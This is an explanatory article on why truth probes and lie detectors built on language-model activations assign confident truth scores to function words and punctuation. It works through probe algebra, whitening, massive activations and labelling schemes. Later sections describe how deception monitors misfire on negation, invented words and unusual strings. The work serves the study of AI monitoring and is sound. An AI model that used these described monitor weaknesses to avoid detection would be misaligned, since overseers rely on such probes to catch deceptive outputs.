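# Why truth probes assign truth values to function words and punctuation, and how to test for it

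## What a truth probe measures at each word

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true. Researchers use these probes to study how models represent facts, and some hope to build lie detectors with them. Most truth probes learn from whole statements, but they can also compute a score at each word, including "the", "is" and even "?", none of which asserts anything.

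Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give one such case in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Their probe uses the 13th layer of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The text contains a false claim about where a city lies, and ends in a question mark. At the period after the claim, the probe gives 0.39, which correctly counts as "false". At the question mark, it gives 0.95, which counts as "true", although the claim is the same.

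### From activation to score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It then passes them through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B), and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. A probe takes its input from one layer and processes one activation at a time.

Most truth probes are linear. Write h for the activation. The probe has a list of weights w, as long as h, and an offset b, and it computes

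z = w·h + b

The probe computes z by multiplying each number in h by its weight, adding up the products and adding b. Moving h in the direction of w raises z, which is why people call w a "truth direction". The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts z to a value between 0 and 1, with z = 0 giving 0.5. If the printed values in the opening case are plain sigmoid outputs, z is about −0.45 for the period (p = 0.39) and about +2.94 for the question mark (p = 0.95), so the wrong classification is more than six times as far from the boundary at z = 0 as the right one.

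The formula gives a z to any activation of the right length, whether or not there is a claim to judge, and that z is zero only by coincidence. The value p is also not a probability in the ordinary sense. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, the sigmoid puts scores between 0 and 1 without calibrating them, so we can't assume that 95% of the statements with a score of 0.95 are true. It is hard to say what a score of 0.95 would mean for a question mark. The first version of the paper, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), lists four things that a score of 0.5 could mean: the model lacks the relevant information, the probe needs more training, the sentence is a request and has no truth value, or the claim is unfinished, as in "Boston is in".

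There are two common recipes for finding w. Logistic regression searches for the weights and offset that minimise a loss which grows steeply for confident wrong answers. The mean-difference probe does no searching. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls this "mass-mean probing" and argues for it with a geometric picture. Suppose the model represents some other feature along a direction that is not at right angles to truth. Logistic regression tilts w away from that feature to widen the margin between the two groups, so w separates the training data well but does not point along truth. For new data from the same distribution, the paper allows a similar correction, multiplying the mass-mean w by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the two groups, which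 turns the probe into Fisher's linear discriminant analysis. The probe in the opening case has this correction.

A plain probe always leans toward true or false, but conformal prediction lets it abstain. The researcher holds out a calibration set of statements with known labels and computes a "nonconformity" of e^(−y·z) for each, where z is the probe's score and y is +1 for true and −1 for false. The value is large when the score points away from the label. For a new activation, the procedure tries both labels and rejects any label whose nonconformity would rank in roughly the highest tenth of the calibration values. If exactly one label remains, the score lies in the conformal region and the probe commits to that label. If both or neither remain, the probe abstains and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad print 0.5, so the printed values 0.39 and 0.95 were both commitments.

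The set of surviving labels contains the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, provided that the new data are exchangeable with the calibration data (roughly, that they come from the same source). A question mark at the end of a longer text is not exchangeable with the last tokens of bare statements about cities. Nonconformity for "true" also keeps decreasing as z grows, so the region for "true" is everything above some cutoff. An activation unlike anything in the calibration set still falls inside that region if z is large enough. With this measure, the probe can abstain only when z falls between the two classes.

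### Reading from left to right

Models such as Llama use causal attention, so each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) notes that only the final token's activation can depend on the entire statement, and earlier researchers trained their probes at that position.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divide the sentence "The city of Riga is in Latvia." into a pre-actualized part, "The city of Riga is in", which does not yet make a claim, and an actualized part, "Latvia", which completes it. If "Estonia" replaces "Latvia", the activations on the first six words stay exactly the same, because the model has not yet processed the word that differs. Any probe, however it was trained, must give those six words the same scores in the true sentence and the false one, so a score at "in" cannot measure whether this particular claim is true.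 At the period, the model has processed the whole claim, so the scores can differ.

"Is" and "in" usually come before the claim is complete, while the period and the question mark come after, so function words and punctuation do not form one group. Whether a word comes before or after also depends on which claim is meant. In a text of two sentences, the "The" that opens the second sentence comes after the first claim and before the second, and its activation may well hold information about the sentence that has just ended.

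### Which tokens get a label

Training data for a truth probe usually have one label per statement. Researchers must choose which activations to pair with that label, and their choice considerably affects the probe's output at tokens like "the" and "?".

The most common choice is to train probes on the last token only. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, joined each question to an answer and trained their probes on activations at the final token of the pair. Marks and Tegmark used the closing punctuation mark. They found it cleaner than the word before it, where activations sometimes differed mainly according to the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. A probe trained this way gets no training on activations from other positions, even if it is later applied to them.

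With broadcast labels, the researcher copies the statement's label to every token, so "The", "city" and "of" are all labeled false in a false statement. This yields many more training examples, but some of them contradict each other. In the Riga pair, the same activation at "in" appears once with the label "true" and once with the label "false".

A researcher can also label specific words. *Try training token-level probes*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, was motivated by the complaint that ordinary probe scores are often "all over the place". The post used Claude Haiku, a small model from the company Anthropic, to mark the exact tokens that make an answer false. Those tokens were labeled 1, and all others were labeled 0, including the rest of each false answer. A 0 therefore means "no falsehood at this word" rather than "true".

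Finally, the label can belong to the statement's tokens as a set, or "bag", rather than to each token. A bag is positive if at least one of its tokens is positive, and negative otherwise. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe uses multiple-instance learning, which has to identify the positive tokens.

For the false statement "The city of Riga is in Estonia." the schemes come out as follows.

| Labelling scheme | "The" | "in" | "Estonia" | "." |
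|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | unused | unused | unused | false |
| Broadcast labels | false | false | false | false |
| Chosen words | 0 | 0 | 1 (falsehood here) | 0 |
| Bag of tokens | no label of its own | no label of its own | no label of its own | no label of its own; the set is "false" |

Training at the last token came first, and word-by-word scores followed within months. In April 2023 Azaria and Mitchell, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying*, trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They trained it on five topics at a time and tested it on a sixth, according to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025). Linear probes soon replaced such networks, and Marks and Tegmark's paper appeared that October. In the same month Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, presented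 a lie detector that scores each token by summing negated "honesty" scores over several layers at that position. Honesty and truth are different properties, but displays of this kind visibly assign scores to function words. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) still trains at the last token, fitting logistic regression to its activation.

### Three readings of a high score on a function word

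A confident score at "in" or "?" has three plausible explanations. All three can be right in different places, since a period and an "in" from the same sentence may need different ones.

One possibility is that the probe follows a spurious proxy, a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but isn't truth. A mean-difference direction contains every feature whose average differs between the true and the false statements, and logistic regression will use any feature that lowers its loss. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) raises this worry about probes trained and tested on one or a few similar datasets. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports earlier findings that truth probes also correlate with sentence length and word frequency. Marks and Tegmark suggest a subtler proxy, close association between words. "Beijing" and "China" are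 closely associated whatever the sentence says about them, so a probe can do well on "X is in Y" from association alone, but not once the statements are negated. A probe trained only at the last token is also never penalised for a high score at "the".

If the proxy reading is right, the score should depend on the token and its surroundings and hardly change when the claim's truth value changes. A question mark that scores high after a false claim should also score high after a true one, and after a text with no claim in it. If a researcher rebuilds the training data so that the proxy no longer correlates with truth, a probe retrained on that data should no longer give the question mark a high score.

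The summary reading is that the model stores a judgement of the claim's truth at the function word or punctuation mark, and the probe detects it. Processing later tokens may require information about the clause as a whole, and computing that once, at the end of the clause, takes less computation than repeating it at every later position. A period has little meaning of its own, which may leave room for this information. When Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between a true and a false prompt, swapping those at the end of the statement and its closing punctuation changed how likely the model was to answer "TRUE" rather than "FALSE". They hypothesise that these activations represent the statement's truth, and they credit Tigges and colleagues (2023) with the earlier observation that models encode information about clauses at the punctuation that ends them.

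On this reading, the score at the period should drop when "Estonia" replaces "Latvia", although the period itself is the same. Scores at tokens before the claim is complete should not differ between the two versions. Overwriting the activation at the period should change what the model later outputs about the claim. In the opening case, the probe gives the two marks conflicting scores for a single claim, so it can be reading a correct summary of that claim from at most one of them.

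Another possible explanation is anticipation, where the score at a word reflects whether the model expects what comes next to be true. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and tracking truth helps with that if true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on data with this property. It memorised individual facts within a few steps and more slowly learned to separate true from false along a line, which lowered its loss on later tokens. They report a corresponding pattern in pretrained models. Their account is about truth encodings in general, so applying it to function words is a small extension. If the model estimates how reliable the text is, that estimate would be useful at the "in" before a country name, where the model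 must predict the country. A high score there would then mean roughly that the model expects the correct country next.

This is consistent with reading from left to right, because the estimate depends on earlier text. The score at "in" must still be the same whether "Latvia" or "Estonia" follows. But it should fall if three false statements come before "The city of Riga is in", and rise if three true ones do. The more true statements tend to appear together in a set of texts, the better the score should predict whether the coming claim is true. When the claim opens the text, the model has only the claim's first words to go on, so the score at "in" should be a poor predictor of whether the claim will be true.

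## Why training can give function words a score

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the periods that end a thousand short statements, then uses it to score every word and punctuation mark in a new text. Simple algebra shows where the scores for "the", "in" or a question mark come from.

### Scores at tokens outside the training data

Write m_F for the average activation of the final tokens in the training data, and m_t for the average activation of some other type of token, such as question marks. The average score is w·m_F + b at the final tokens and w·m_t + b at the question marks. Subtracting the first from the second removes b:

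shift = w·(m_t − m_F)

When the training set has equal numbers of true and false statements, the average score at the final tokens is usually close to zero, so the average score at question marks roughly equals the shift. Question marks and periods differ in many ways unrelated to truth, and m_t − m_F includes all of these differences. The shift is positive if m_t − m_F happens to point along w, and negative if it points the other way.

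No training example constrains this shift. The loss depends on w only through the scores of the training activations. If a vector v is at right angles to all the differences between training activations, adding v to w changes every training score by the same amount, and adjusting b cancels the change. The loss stays the same, but the shift at question marks changes by v·(m_t − m_F). An activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, and the differences between 1,000 training activations span at most 999 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,097 dimensions for v.

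Usual methods such as the mean-difference probe and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights give a w that contains no such v. This follows from a convention about the size of the weights, not from evidence about question marks. The rest of w, which separates periods after true statements from periods after false ones, also shifts the score.

The shift's effect on the probe's labels depends on its size relative to the gap between true and false statements. Suppose true statements average +1 at the period and false ones −1, and the shift at question marks is +3. If the model keeps the same information about the claim at both marks, question marks will average +4 after true claims and +2 after false ones. The probe will label all of them "true", although the averages still differ by 2. The model may therefore store a correct judgement at a question mark even when the probe's label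 there is wrong, and subtracting the average question-mark score would recover that judgement.

If w were unrelated to the difference between the two marks, the shift would be small. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. A shift of half the gap is enough to put one of the classes on the boundary. With a plain mean-difference probe, the shift would reach that size only if the average question mark lay about 32 times as far from the average period as the true mean lies from the false one. So a frequent error of this kind needs a further cause, either in the weights or in the activations.

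### Directions that barely vary in training

One possible cause is the covariance correction, also called whitening. When the features vary independently, it divides each entry of the mean difference by that feature's variance, because even a small difference between the classes is informative if the feature hardly varies within each class.

A hypothetical example with two features shows the risk. The average true statement is at (1, 0.01) and the average false one is at (−1, −0.01). Within each class, the features have variances of 0.25 and 0.0025. The plain mean difference is (2, 0.02), and the whitened direction is (2/0.25, 0.02/0.0025) = (8, 8).

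The two directions classify statements like those in training almost equally well. The average true statement is 2.00 standard deviations from the boundary on the plain direction and 2.01 on the whitened one. If the features are normally distributed, the accuracies are 97.7% and 97.8%, so the whitened direction gets about one more statement right in every 2,000. A question mark after a false claim might have an activation at (−1, 3). Its first feature equals the average for false statements, but its second is far outside the usual range.

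- Plain: 2·(−1) + 0.02·3 = −1.94
- Whitened: 8·(−1) + 8·3 = +16

The plain direction gives "false", and the whitened one gives "true" with a score of +16, twice the average for true statements (8.08). The second feature has a standard deviation of 0.05 in training, so a value of 3 is about sixty standard deviations from the values the weight of 8 was fitted to. Conformal prediction wouldn't catch the error, because +16 is well inside the region for "true".

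The opening case fits this pattern, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe uses the whitened direction, but that doesn't prove whitening produced the question mark's score of 0.95. Scoring the same question mark along the plain mean difference would show how much of the score comes from whitening.

Dropping the correction altogether has a price that the two-feature case hides. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions:

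w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives strong whitening, and a very large λ gives the plain mean difference. They took last-token activations from three language models, for true and false answers to questions and, separately, for positive and negative reviews. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It was 0.96–0.98 when λ was near the average within-class variance, but 0.60–0.89 for the plain mean difference.

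This moderate amount of whitening would also fix the illustrative case. The average variance there is about 0.126, and setting λ to that value gives a direction of about (5.3, 0.16) and a score of −4.85 at the question mark. The score changes sign only when λ falls below about 4% of the average variance. So a researcher might keep most of the accuracy and avoid most of the shift, although Sadeghi and Becker's probing results are for final tokens and don't show what happens at other words.

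The danger is greatest with few training examples. If there are fewer statements than dimensions, Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker show that as λ approaches zero, w_λ approaches the part of the mean difference that lies in directions where the training activations don't vary within either class. If every training statement ends in a period, much of the difference between a period and a question mark may lie in these directions.

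Logistic regression has the same problem. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, it also finds the whitened direction, given enough data.

Real activations have many directions of low variance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that truth data in an 8,192-dimensional space vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. The paper therefore compares probes using a cosine similarity that weights each direction by its variance in the test data. This weighted similarity predicted how well a probe would do in another domain with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In the two-feature case, the ordinary cosine between the plain and whitened directions is 0.71, and the weighted one is 0.999. Two probes can thus agree on nearly every statement and still disagree completely on a question mark, because the weights on which they differ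 have little effect except on unusual activations.

### Very large values at delimiters

The other candidate is an unusually large difference between the activations themselves. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries in a model's activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. They call an entry "massive" if its size is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In one middle-layer example from LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median was 0.2.

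These entries occur at only a few tokens. In LLaMA2-13B they appear just at the start of the text. In LLaMA2-7B they also appear at the first period or line break. In a third group of models, which includes LLaMA2-70B and Mistral-7B, they appear at several delimiters and at certain words with little meaning, such as "and", "from" and "of". Some of the tokens with these entries are therefore also tokens whose truth scores look strange.

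These large entries could affect a probe even if it gives them little weight. A weight of 0.001 on an entry of 2,600 adds 2.6 to z, which raises p from 0.5 to 0.93. Suppose a probe on LLaMA2-7B is trained on single statements. Each final period is then the first period in its text, so it has the large entries, and the probe's offset b compensates for them. In a text of two sentences, the second period lacks these entries, so its score is 2.6 lower. The same claim with the same punctuation could then get a different label just because another sentence comes before it.

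This role in truth probes is a hypothesis, since the experiments of Sun and colleagues concern the language model's own performance rather than probes. A direct test would remove the affected entries from both the training and the test activations and check whether the strange scores disappear. It would also need to control how the text begins. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B the first period has massive entries when the text starts with an ordinary word, but not when a special beginning-of-text token comes first.

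Whitening may help here, although it does harm in the two-feature case. The largest entry in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. That is small relative to the mean, but an ordinary entry has a standard deviation of around 0.5. With 500 true and 500 false statements and the same spread, the class means would typically differ by about 9 on the largest entry by chance alone, and a plain mean-difference probe would use that difference as a weight. Whitening divides the weight by 141², or about 20,000. Statements built on one template would probably vary less than Sun and colleagues' texts, which would make the chance weight smaller.

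Sun and colleagues' interventions suggest that the large values serve as constants. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B reduced average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while replacing them with their averages left it at 68.94%. If replacing a value with its average barely changes accuracy, the value is unlikely to record whether a particular claim is true. Sun and colleagues suggest that delimiters hold these constants because they have little meaning of their own. The same argument supports the idea that periods hold summaries of the preceding clause. Periods could hold both, since the constants in LLaMA2-7B take up only two of the entries and leave thousands for other information.

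### Features that accompany truth

In the cases so far, the misleading feature didn't need to correlate much with truth in the training data. When it does, training directly favors a probe that uses it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use such features even when the model represents truth clearly enough for perfect classification.

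They assume conditions that favour the probe. One set of features depends only on the concept the probe should detect, a separate set carries other information, and a linear probe can classify every training example correctly from the concept features alone. The probe maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. On separable data, logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution if trained long enough.

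The examples nearest to the boundary determine the margin. If the other features also separate those examples correctly, giving these features a small weight moves the nearest examples further from the boundary. The more distant examples are far enough away that a small weight won't bring them inside the margin, so the margin grows. The solution with the largest margin must therefore give the other features some weight, even though accuracy was already 100% without them.

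For example, suppose two numbers represent each statement, the first for truth and the second for something irrelevant. Two true statements are at (1, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and two false ones are at (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 0.5). A probe that uses only the first number classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. The direction (1, 0.5) also classifies all four correctly, but with a margin of about 1.12, so margin-based training selects it instead. A question mark at (−1, 3) then scores −1 + 0.5·3 = +0.5, which is "true", whereas the first number alone would give −1, which is "false".

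In this example, the irrelevant feature has the same average in both classes. It helps only because it matches the label for the two hardest statements, so a probe can still give weight to a feature that is uncorrelated with truth over the whole dataset. The plain mean difference is (4, 0), which gives the feature no weight. Kumar and colleagues' result is about margins and does not cover mean-difference probes.

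One of their experiments used function words. The task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the probes were trained to detect negation words such as "no", "never" and "nothing", which often go with contradiction in such datasets. They started with a task classifier that didn't use negation. They then trained a probe for negation, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated these two steps. If the probes had found only negation, the task classifier should have kept its accuracy. Its accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction except zero.

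The drop in accuracy has to be compared with the zero-correlation case, because enough rounds of removal destroy everything. On a synthetic dataset, accuracy eventually fell to 50% even without correlation. None of these experiments involves a truth probe, and the main model was RoBERTa, which processes a sentence in both directions at once. The experiments show that probes can mix in correlated features under good conditions, but not how often truth probes do so.

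Truth probes provide similar but less direct evidence. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, a logistic probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, reached 82.28% accuracy on held-out questions from that set but averaged 54.44% on eight other datasets. The mean-difference probe fell from 77.08% to 50.71%. Reliance on proxies would explain these drops, but so would the model representing truth differently in different tasks. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues (2026) attribute such drops to probes picking up surface patterns in the wording. They report better results from a method that uses only the changes in activations between layers, but better results alone don't show what the older probes were using.

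### What broadcast labels teach

Broadcast labels give the probe training examples at function words, which removes the freedom described above, but the target they set is easy to misread.

Consider a group of training tokens whose activations are identical, and let q be the share with the label "false". The probe has to give them all the same output p, its probability for "false". Their average logistic loss is

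L(p) = −q·ln p − (1 − q)·ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero at p = q. The best output is therefore the share of false labels among tokens the probe can't distinguish. More generally, it is P(label | token and context), the probability of the statement's label given everything the activation contains. This follows because logistic regression fits the probe to make the observed labels as probable as possible, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* notes.

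Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 true and 1,000 false answers, and that a question mark occurs once in 60 of the true ones and once in 240 of the false ones. A probe that has access only to the identity of the token should give

P(false | "?") = 240 / (60 + 240) = 0.8

The value 0.8 is correct for this dataset, because four in five answers with a question mark are false. It is an error only if someone reads it as a judgement of the claim, or applies the probe to texts where question marks are equally common in true and false answers. The right value for those texts would be 0.5, but the probe would still output 0.8.

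Words that come before the claim is complete get their scores in the same way. If the dataset pairs "The city of Riga is in" with one correct country and three wrong ones, the best score at "in" is P(false) = 0.75. With one correct country and one wrong one, it is 0.5. Balanced pairs train the probe to give a neutral score at these words, which training on last tokens alone does not do.

A difference in length between true and false answers can shift every score. If true answers have 10 tokens and false ones 15, the 2,000 answers supply 10,000 tokens labelled "true" and 15,000 labelled "false". A word that makes up the same share of tokens in both kinds of answer will then get P(false) = 0.6. Giving each answer the same total weight in training would remove this bias.

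None of this explains the opening case, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained that probe only on last tokens. A high score at "?" can come from a shift that training didn't constrain or from a frequency that training reproduced, and these causes need different fixes.

### From token scores to a statement score

To judge a whole statement, researchers often combine the token scores, and the choice of pooling decides how much one question mark matters. Take an answer of ten tokens, with a question mark at P(false) = 0.8 and nine neutral tokens at 0.5. The mean is

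(0.8 + 9·0.5) / 10 = 0.53

The maximum stays at 0.8. With a cutoff of 0.5, the mean and the maximum both still give "false", but a little evidence from the other words is enough to reverse the mean's result. If three of the nine tokens score 0.3 because the claim is true, the mean falls to 0.47 and the answer counts as true, while the maximum is still 0.8 and gives "false".

Averaging doesn't separate the relevant word from the others either, so it weakens a real sign of falsehood as much as a stray score. If "Estonia" scores 0.95 in a false statement about Riga and the other nine tokens are neutral at 0.5, the mean is only 0.545. In an answer of fifty tokens, it would be 0.509.

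When a text's score is its highest token score, longer texts are more likely to score high by mistake. Suppose that each neutral token has a 2% chance of a stray high score, independently of the others. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, in an answer with ten such tokens, and about 64% in an answer with fifty. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use the highest token score when they apply last-token probes to whole statements, and performance drops substantially. Part of the drop may occur because a single error can change the maximum, rather than because the error rate per token is high.

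### No class for "no claim here"

A two-class probe outputs p for "true" and 1 − p for "false", so a low score for one means a high score for the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to this even for complete statements. A model may have little support for a claim about an unfamiliar city and equally little for its negation, say 0.1 for each, but a probe that outputs 0.1 for "true" must output 0.9 for "false".

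The closest a probe can come to giving a function word no truth value is p = 0.5. A last-token probe would rarely land near 0.5 by chance, even if its scores at function words didn't favor either label on average. If z at "in" is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3, only about 13% of its scores will fall between −0.5 and +0.5, which corresponds to p between 0.38 and 0.62. The rest will lean clearly toward one of the labels.

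Broadcast labels can bring the score for "in" close to 0.5 if the data are balanced, but a finished claim can also score 0.5. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a third class to separate "neither" from uncertainty between true and false. This works for function words only if the training examples include words where no claim has been completed.

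## What word-by-word displays of probe scores show

Much of the evidence about function words comes from short texts in which a researcher colours each word by its probe score and points out the words with strange colours. This is a quick way to notice a problem, but the display also depends on choices unrelated to the text.

### How a display is made

To make a display, a researcher picks one layer, computes z and p at every token, and maps p to a shade on a colour scale. Some displays also have a rule for abstention.

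The same number can mean different things in neighbouring panels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad print a value beneath each word. For their mean-difference probe, 0 means "false", 1 means "true" and 0.5 means that the probe abstained. For their probes that each detect a single label, 0 means abstention, so a 0 under "in" is a confident "false" in one panel and an abstention in the next.

The strength of the colours depends partly on the size of the weights. Multiplying w and b by six doesn't change the sign of any z, so a plain probe gives the same labels. But a z of 0.5 becomes 3, p rises from 0.62 to 0.95, and a pale word turns dark. In logistic regression, the penalty on large weights affects their size. In *Try training token-level probes*, Heimersheim weakened the penalty on a probe trained on averaged activations. The display became sharper, but the high-scoring words were still the wrong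 ones.

Conformal abstention doesn't have this weakness. When all scores grow by the same factor, the calibration scores grow with them and keep the same ranking, so the probe commits at the same words. Committed labels are therefore better than colours for comparing probes.

A colour scale can also make a committed label look neutral. In the opening case, the probe labelled the period "false" at a p of 0.39 rather than abstaining. The nonconformity measure e^(−y·z) puts the cutoffs for "true" and "false" at equal distances on either side of z = 0, so if the printed values are plain sigmoid outputs, the probe can abstain only somewhere between 0.39 and 0.61. On a colour scale centred on 0.5, the correct label at the period looks almost neutral, while the wrong label at the question mark, with 0.95, is dark.

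Other color scales distort in other ways. If the scale is stretched to fit the lowest and highest scores in each text, a text with scores between 0.48 and 0.52 shows as much color contrast as one with scores between 0.05 and 0.95. Heimersheim's post uses a scale from white to red for the probability of a falsehood, so 0.5 appears as pink. A reader may take that for a mild warning, although a score of 0.5 favors neither true nor false.

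The choice of layer matters too. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show scores from the 13th layer of Llama-3-8B because their mean-difference probe performed best there on city statements. That performance was measured on final tokens, so the layer may not be typical for words like "in" or "the". Across the 16 models they studied, the truth signal was often concentrated in the third quarter of the layers, or layers 17 to 24 of a 32-layer model. Scores from those layers might look quite different.

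Combining scores across layers, as Zou and colleagues do in their lie detector, can hide a pattern. A word that scores +3 in one layer and −3 in another averages to zero and looks neutral. A grid with a row for each layer would show both scores, though it is harder to read.

### Seven short texts

The display for the mean-difference probe covers seven texts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad require a probe that has found truth to give no label before the claim is complete and to keep the same label from then on.

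The probe fails the first requirement in five of the seven texts because it gives definite labels to words that appear before the claim is complete. These labels can't be evaluations of the claim, though they may reflect anticipation of it.

The opening case fails the second requirement. It is one of two texts that put a claim inside a conversational question. The probe also makes mistakes on the other, which has the form "Hey, … Is this correct?" The seventh text makes no claim, yet the probe gives some of its words confident labels. No missing word could make those labels correct, so this is the clearest error in the display.

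Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran the same check on support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that look for a wide margin between two groups. They trained three on last tokens, one each to recognise statements that are true, false and neither. These probes mislabel fewer words than the mean-difference probe. But in the text that asks "Is this correct?", the probe for "true" gives high scores to "this", "is" and "?". In the opening case, the probe for "false" labels some words before the claim is complete. So training with a third class doesn't necessarily stop probes from assigning truth values to function words if all the examples of that class are last tokens too.

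Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count the scores on "this", "is" and "?" as errors because these words have no truth value of their own. But a score on a word that comes after the claim is not necessarily an error. In "Is this correct?", "this" refers to the claim, and a model about to answer the question could use a judgement of the claim at that point. If the claim is true, a "true" label on "this" might correctly reflect what the model has stored. Replacing the claim with a false one and checking whether the label changes would test this.

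The multiple-instance probe, which learns from all the tokens of a statement, does much better on these seven texts. It labels only words in the part that completes the claim.

### Scattered scores and unusual words

Word-by-word displays from lie and deception detectors often look worse than those for the seven texts about cities. Heimersheim wrote *Try training token-level probes* after looking at word-by-word scores from deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published in 2025. In some samples, words scored as honest and deceptive were mixed throughout the text. In others, nearly every word scored as deceptive. Neither pattern helps a person or a monitoring model find the passage that contains the lie.

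Heimersheim lists several possible causes and what to expect from each. If the training data contain a spurious correlation, probes trained on the same data should show the same strange pattern in different models. If the training method is at fault, changing it should change the pattern. If the model really does represent deception throughout the text, probes trained on different datasets should give high scores to the same words. An informal comparison suggests they don't, since a deception probe trained on roleplaying and one trained on pairs of instructions give different patterns. This is evidence against the idea that the scattered scores simply reflect the model's representation of deception, although the two probes could also differ because they measure different kinds of dishonesty.

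The post also displays scores from truth probes on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, for pairs of answers that differ in whether a stated fact is right. A probe trained on the mean activation of each answer gave scores that fluctuated little but were spread over many words. Picking out only the highest-scoring word didn't help, because it was the same word in both answers of a pair. This observation is useful even from a few samples, because a word that scores highest in both answers can't be the one that makes one of them wrong.

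Changing one word at a time is more informative than looking at a single text. Experiments with a lie detector for Mistral-7B give several examples. The detector uses Zou and colleagues' design and was trained on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements. Its scores range from 0 (dishonest) to 1 (honest). It works well on the task closest to its training, in which a prompt asks for either a fact or a lie about some topic. About three quarters of the token scores are above 0.8 for facts and below 0.1 for lies.

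The detector reacts to negation. It signals dishonesty if the reply to "Do you like dogs?" is "No", but not if it is "Yes". It also signals dishonesty when the model correctly gives a negative answer to factual questions such as "Can dogs breathe underwater?"

The detector also reacts to unusual words. One prompt asks how many dollars remain if someone has 10 and spends 3. Replacing "dollars" with the invented word "qubiots" changes the detector's scores, although the arithmetic is the same and the model answers correctly both times. Similarly, a Python function that prints "do as i say" ten times triggers the detector much more strongly than one that prints "hello world", a standard example in programming lessons.

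These swaps hold the correctness of the answer fixed, so a change in truth can't explain the change in score. The detector may instead track whether the model is recalling something familiar. Facts are more often familiar than lies are, so a probe trained on facts and lies could learn to detect familiarity. If so, an unusual word can affect the scores of the ordinary words that follow it.

These results vary between models, however. A detector made in the same way for Phi-3 hardly reacts to reasoning problems or fiction. It also hardly reacts when the model invents answers to unanswerable questions, which the Mistral-7B detector does pick up. The results also depend on the training sample. With a different random subset of the data, the Mistral-7B scores on single words separated invented answers from factual ones much less clearly, although averages over whole answers still separated them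 well. A detector can therefore be useful for judging whole answers even when its scores on single words are misleading.

One clear use of word-by-word displays is finding examples to examine more closely. Two responses labeled as lies looked honest at almost every word. In both, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and said something true, for instance that Shakespeare's works are widely admired. The labels were wrong, but an average over all responses would have counted these cases as the detector's mistakes.

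### The objection about untrained positions

Someone defending last-token probes could reply that most of these displays misuse them, because the maker of such a probe makes no claim about its scores on "city" or "in". In *Try training token-level probes*, Heimersheim concedes that nobody intended the mean probe to score individual words either.

The conformal guarantee doesn't support the critics either, because words in the middle of a sentence are not exchangeable with final periods. Even for exchangeable data, the 90% is an average over all the data, so coverage could be 95% for common kinds of statement and 50% for a rare one. The guarantee concerns how often the surviving labels include the correct one, so it is meaningless at a word like "in", where neither "true" nor "false" is correct.

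A probe could track truth at the period and still give arbitrary scores at other tokens, because training left those scores unconstrained. A strange score at "in" is therefore weak evidence about what the probe tracks at the period. This objection undermines one inference that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad draw from the displays, that the mean-difference probe may have captured proxies or spurious correlations.

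They reply that a probe that works only at the end of a factual claim can't be applied to ordinary text, where nobody marks those endpoints. Monitoring a long answer requires choosing which tokens to score. Scoring only periods would help, but some periods belong to abbreviations, and many claims end in the middle of a sentence, as in "Riga, which is in Latvia, lies on the Baltic coast." Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add that information about a claim may not survive until the final token, so scoring only the period could miss it.

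The reply is convincing for anyone who wants to use a probe as a monitor, but it doesn't show that the probe measures the wrong thing at the positions where it was trained. The multiple-instance probe also requires the position where each claim is completed, but only during training, when the researcher builds the statements and can mark it.

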